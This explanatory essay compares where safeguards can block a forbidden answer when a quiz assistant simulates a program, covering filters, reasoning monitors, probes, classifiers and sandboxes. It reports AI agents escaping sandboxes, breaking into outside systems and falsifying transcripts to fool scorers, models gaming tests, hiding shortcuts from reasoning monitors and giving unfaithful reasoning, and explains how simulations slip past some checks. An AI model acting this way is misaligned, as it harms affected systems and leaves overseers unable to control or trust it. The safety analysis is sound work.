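When a contestant asks the quiz assistant to simulate `print(7 * 13)`, the developer and the quiz company can block the answer, 91, at several points. Some safeguards are built into the model, for example through training. Others are separate programs that read text or limit what tool calls can do. Each safeguard works from different information, so a simulation can hide the answer from some of them.

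### One request from prompt to effect

The table follows two requests, neither of which involves a real interpreter.

| Safeguard | What it works from | Simulated `print(7 * 13)` | Scene in which a teacher reads out the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and training | The conversation | The model may decline, or may decide that the rule does not cover program output | The model may end the scene early, or may let the teacher speak |
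| Prompt filter | The request | The sum is there, but 91 is not | Neither the sum nor 91 is there |
| Check on written reasoning | The chain of thought | 91 may be missing | 91 may be missing |
| Probe | The activations | May detect the answer, if the probe works on simulated programs | May detect the answer, if the probe works on stories |
| Output filter | The reply, and often the request too | 91 must appear in some form | 91 must appear in some form |
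| Permission check or sandbox | Tool calls | There is no tool call to check | There is no tool call to check |

A prompt filter that can multiply would catch the one-line program. For longer programs, the filter would have to do more of the simulation itself, and no filter can predict the output of every program. To judge the story, the filter would also need the earlier conversation, because the request alone does not show which answer the teacher reads out.

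A check on written reasoning is most likely to miss the shortest programs, because a model can run them without writing anything down, as when it multiplies 7 by 13. Longer simulations depend on written working, so a program that needs hundreds of steps will usually appear in the reasoning, at least in part.

The output filter has the simplest task, because a contestant can learn the answer only from the reply. A search for "91" would catch both the terminal output and the teacher's line, but it would miss "ninety-one" and wrongly block a reply that mentions 1991. A classifier that reads both the question and the reply could avoid these mistakes.

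If the assistant has a real interpreter, the company can also stop it from running contestants' programs. A sandbox would not help, because printing a number doesn't damage the machine.

### What the developers' rules imply for a role

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The new version organises the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). OpenAI's boundaries still come first, followed by developers' instructions and then users', according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

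A role is normally an instruction from a developer or a user. Under this order, it can change the model's voice and manner but cannot remove boundaries that OpenAI has set, which should hold whether the model is playing a villain or simulating a terminal. The quiz company's rule should likewise outrank a contestant's request to simulate a program.

The Spec also describes minimising harm as accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. This matters when a user supplies content and asks the model to transform it. If a contestant pastes in a text that already contains 91 and asks for a French translation, the translation and the simulated program's output both contain the number, but only the program's output tells the contestant something new. Translating a dangerous recipe is different, because it could help someone who couldn't read the original.

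A new subsection of the Spec, "consider context carefully", explains how the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people want. Context distinguishes a contestant from one of the company's engineers when both send the same program. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases. A simulated interpreter is a difficult case because an accurate simulation may require output that another rule forbids.

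Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduces a document that Anthropic uses in training to describe Claude's intended values and behaviour and the kind of entity the company would like it to be. By its own terms, *Claude's Constitution* has final authority over the company's other guidance. Since the document concerns Claude's values as a whole, the natural reading is that those values should persist when Claude plays a character, even if its voice changes.

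Anthropic's constitution applies to its mainline, general-access models, and some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. A model built only to imitate a terminal might reasonably need different rules from a chatbot that imitates one on request.

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the document, so the document is evidence of what the company intends, not of what Claude does inside a simulation. Repeating a rule in the system prompt can narrow the gap between intended and actual behaviour, though how much this helped in the tool-call experiments varied widely between models.

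### Reading the chain of thought

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can catch misbehaviour that looks harmless from the model's actions alone. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes OpenAI research from 2025 on a model that cheated by ending software tests early so that they appeared to pass. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of these cases, while one that also read its reasoning caught 95%.

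OpenAI makes a similar case for its current reasoning monitor. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the incident, in which the company concludes that the monitor would have alerted the security team "more than a day before" the break-in. This is an estimate, because the monitor was not running at the time.

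METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the incident, found that the agents had also researched how to edit or delete their transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. Henry reports that METR found small, successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR could not rule out that it had missed better ones. A company that relies on a reasoning monitor should therefore store the reasoning text where the agent cannot change it.

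Even an unaltered chain of thought can leave out what produced the answer. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, researchers added hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions without hints. Asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate was as high as 13% in one production model, but only 0.37% in DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning. The same Claude model looks far less reliable on the test with hints, probably because the two tests measure different things. Contradicting oneself is a much cruder failure than not mentioning a hint.

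### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

Developers who find bad behaviour in a model's reasoning may want to penalise it there. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which this happened by accident. A penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways of scoring well without doing the task properly, also applied to the model's written reasoning.

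Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the detailed results from Google's safety report:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Frequency of words associated with shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the model was improving. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. By a rough calculation, the number mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while the number left out would have risen from about 11 to about 46.

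In a comparable run, Google stopped the penalty from acting on the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change in the original run. The original run was small and was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect in a full-scale run is uncertain.

Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning. If the quiz company trained its assistant not to write 91 in its chain of thought, the assistant might likewise learn to do the sum without writing it out and still print the answer. The company can safely use a reasoning monitor to block individual replies, as long as it doesn't train the assistant on the monitor's verdicts.

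Reasoning monitors may become less useful even without such penalties. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model on a test of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites an OpenAI finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models do more without writing it out, reasoning monitors will miss increasingly long simulated programs.

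### Probes as a second line of defence

That trend is one of Lindsey's reasons for monitoring activations directly. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* adds that a text-only monitor cannot access knowledge that a model holds but does not express, and must itself be capable enough to supervise the model. A probe may avoid the second problem by reading a result that the model has already worked out, such as 91, without simulating the program.

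Anthropic's interpretability team, which Lindsey leads, has shifted towards this kind of work. The team has struggled to fully explain a network's mechanisms but has had more success translating internal activity into text. Anthropic now uses such tools as the basis for monitors in production, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

In the tool-call experiments, the refusal signal was accurate enough for selecting calls to review but not for blocking them automatically. Probes can also lose accuracy when a model speaks as another persona. A developer should therefore measure a probe's accuracy separately on chat, role-play and simulated programs, because the probe could fail on one of them and still have a good average.

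The quiz company also couldn't normally run the probe itself, because a business that rents a model over the internet usually receives only text. The developer would have to run it, and has little reason to do so for one company's quiz answers, though it has good reason to do so for weapons, which concern all its customers.

The British government's AI Security Institute reports in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new, that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could work less well as AI develops.

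### Classifiers on prompts and replies

Developers already use separate classifiers for the most dangerous subjects. Anthropic runs classifiers that guard against misuse for biological weapons, and between April and September 2026 it ran bug bounties that paid outsiders for finding ways past them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company has also built an automated system to search for weaknesses. The goal was for the system to find at least as much as all the bounty participants could together, and Anthropic marked it as completed in October.

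This is a demanding test of a classifier because it includes weaknesses that determined people and machines can find, not only what ordinary users send. But a better search for weaknesses does not by itself show how many dangerous replies the classifiers stop.

A check such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers or Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini may or may not be worth running on every exchange, depending on its detection rate, false-alarm rate and cost. Because forbidden content is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most blocked replies are harmless. Suppose the quiz assistant handles a million exchanges, 100 of which reveal an answer, and a classifier detects 95% of those with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It would block 95 leaks and about 1,000 harmless replies, so only 9% of the blocked replies would be leaks. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise that share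 to about half.

To save money, a developer can have a cheap classifier read everything and pass suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. The average cost per exchange is then

C = c₁ + f · c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two classifiers and f is the share of exchanges that the first one passes on. If the cheap classifier costs 1% as much as generating the reply, the expensive one costs 50%, and the first passes on 2% of exchanges, the total is 1% + 0.02 × 50%, or 2%. The cheap classifier needs to be sensitive, because the expensive one never receives what the first one lets through.

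Ball and colleagues note that an output filter can have more information than a prompt filter, since it can process the request and the reply together. They also show that filters that rewrite suspicious prompts instead of rejecting them have limits in principle too. Rewriting would be a particularly poor choice for a simulator, because if a filter changed a line of the engineers' program, the model might simulate the new program perfectly and still give them the wrong output.

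Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) treats the coverage of its misuse safeguards and their robustness to attack as separate questions. The distinction is useful for simulations, since a classifier that resists every attack in chat might still have gaps in its coverage of terminal logs or film scripts because its training examples contained few of them.

### Permissions and sandboxes

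When a model can use tools, safeguards have to cover its tool calls as well as its text. A filter that reads only the final reply would have missed Gemma's call for a restricted legal file, which the reply described as simulated. A permission check is based on the call itself, so the model's role and its description of what it is doing don't affect the result.

But sandboxes can fail. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and a configuration error in an outside company's test environment gave the models internet access. In a separate test by the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the testers had intentionally given it internet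 access.

Anthropic blames poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. With the cyber safeguards off, little remained to stop the models once the boundary failed. This is a good reason to keep some protection in the model even when a sandbox should make it unnecessary. The sandbox also has to be secure whether or not the model believes its surroundings are real, since a model that mistakes a real system for a simulated one could do damage without intending to.

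Ball and colleagues point out that in some situations, carrying out an action may be the only way to judge how harmful it is. An isolated copy of the system makes it possible to do this at low risk. Having a world model simulate the action first is a weaker substitute, because its prediction can be wrong. Imgrund and colleagues warn that the world model also needs a record of everything the agent has done, so a password that the agent has deleted from the real machine may survive in that record and leak from it.

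### Matching the safeguard to the harm

A safeguard has to stop harmful text, such as instructions for a weapon, before the reply reaches the user, because the text does harm as soon as the wrong person reads it. When the harm requires an action, such as deleting a real database, a safeguard can still prevent it until the command runs.

Even when a program actually runs, the harm can come from the text it prints rather than from an action. When a real interpreter prints 91, the damage to the quiz still happens when the contestant reads the number. Conversely, if a chatbot writes malicious software and the user runs it elsewhere, the harm requires an action, but the chatbot's operator controls only the text. The operator should therefore put a check at the point where its own control ends.

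Checks at these last points do not depend on carry-over, which is a major advantage for simulations. An output filter can catch the answer even if the model has no tendency to refuse when simulating a Python interpreter. The main weakness of outside checks is poor judgement. A security engineer simulating an attack on the company's own server and a criminal planning the same attack may receive almost identical text. A model that has followed the whole conversation may be able to tell them apart, but a filter that reads one reply has little information to do so. Google's report also lists trusted access among its safeguards, which can reduce refusals of legitimate work by giving vetted users more access than the general public.

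Safeguards in the model have drawbacks, many of which affect simulations. If the model falsifies a program's output, the engineers get no warning. An output filter that replaces the reply with a notice also interrupts their work, but they know that something is missing. A probe can be less disruptive, because it reads the activations without changing them and can just record a warning. Activation capping changes the activations and may make characters less convincing.

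Similarly, a safeguard that makes every villain kinder spoils many harmless scenes to prevent very few harmful lines, because even faithfully played villains rarely said anything unsafe in the role-play experiments. A check for dangerous details that someone could use would leave the villain's threats and lies alone.

Checks outside the model cannot fully replace safety training. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without the developer's filters. Safety training is then the only one of the developer's safeguards that remains, and further training can remove it. Safety training also reduces the number of dangerous replies that a filter has to catch. If a model produces a dangerous reply to 10% of harmful requests and an output classifier misses 5% of those replies, only 0.5% of harmful requests get a dangerous reply, provided the two failures are independent.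 They may not be independent in simulations, because an unusual format that weakens refusal could also confuse the classifier. Testers should therefore measure how often both fail on the same request.

For the quiz company, the stakes are low and the forbidden content is easy to recognise. It can keep its written instruction, check every reply to contestants against the answer list, and deny them the code tool. Its engineers can use the same model through a separate account without the instruction or the filter, so that their simulated scoring program prints 91 when it should. A developer worried about biological weapons has reason to use refusal training, a classifier on every exchange and a probe, and to accept some broken simulations in that one subject, because the content is harder to recognise and a single failure could be catastrophic.
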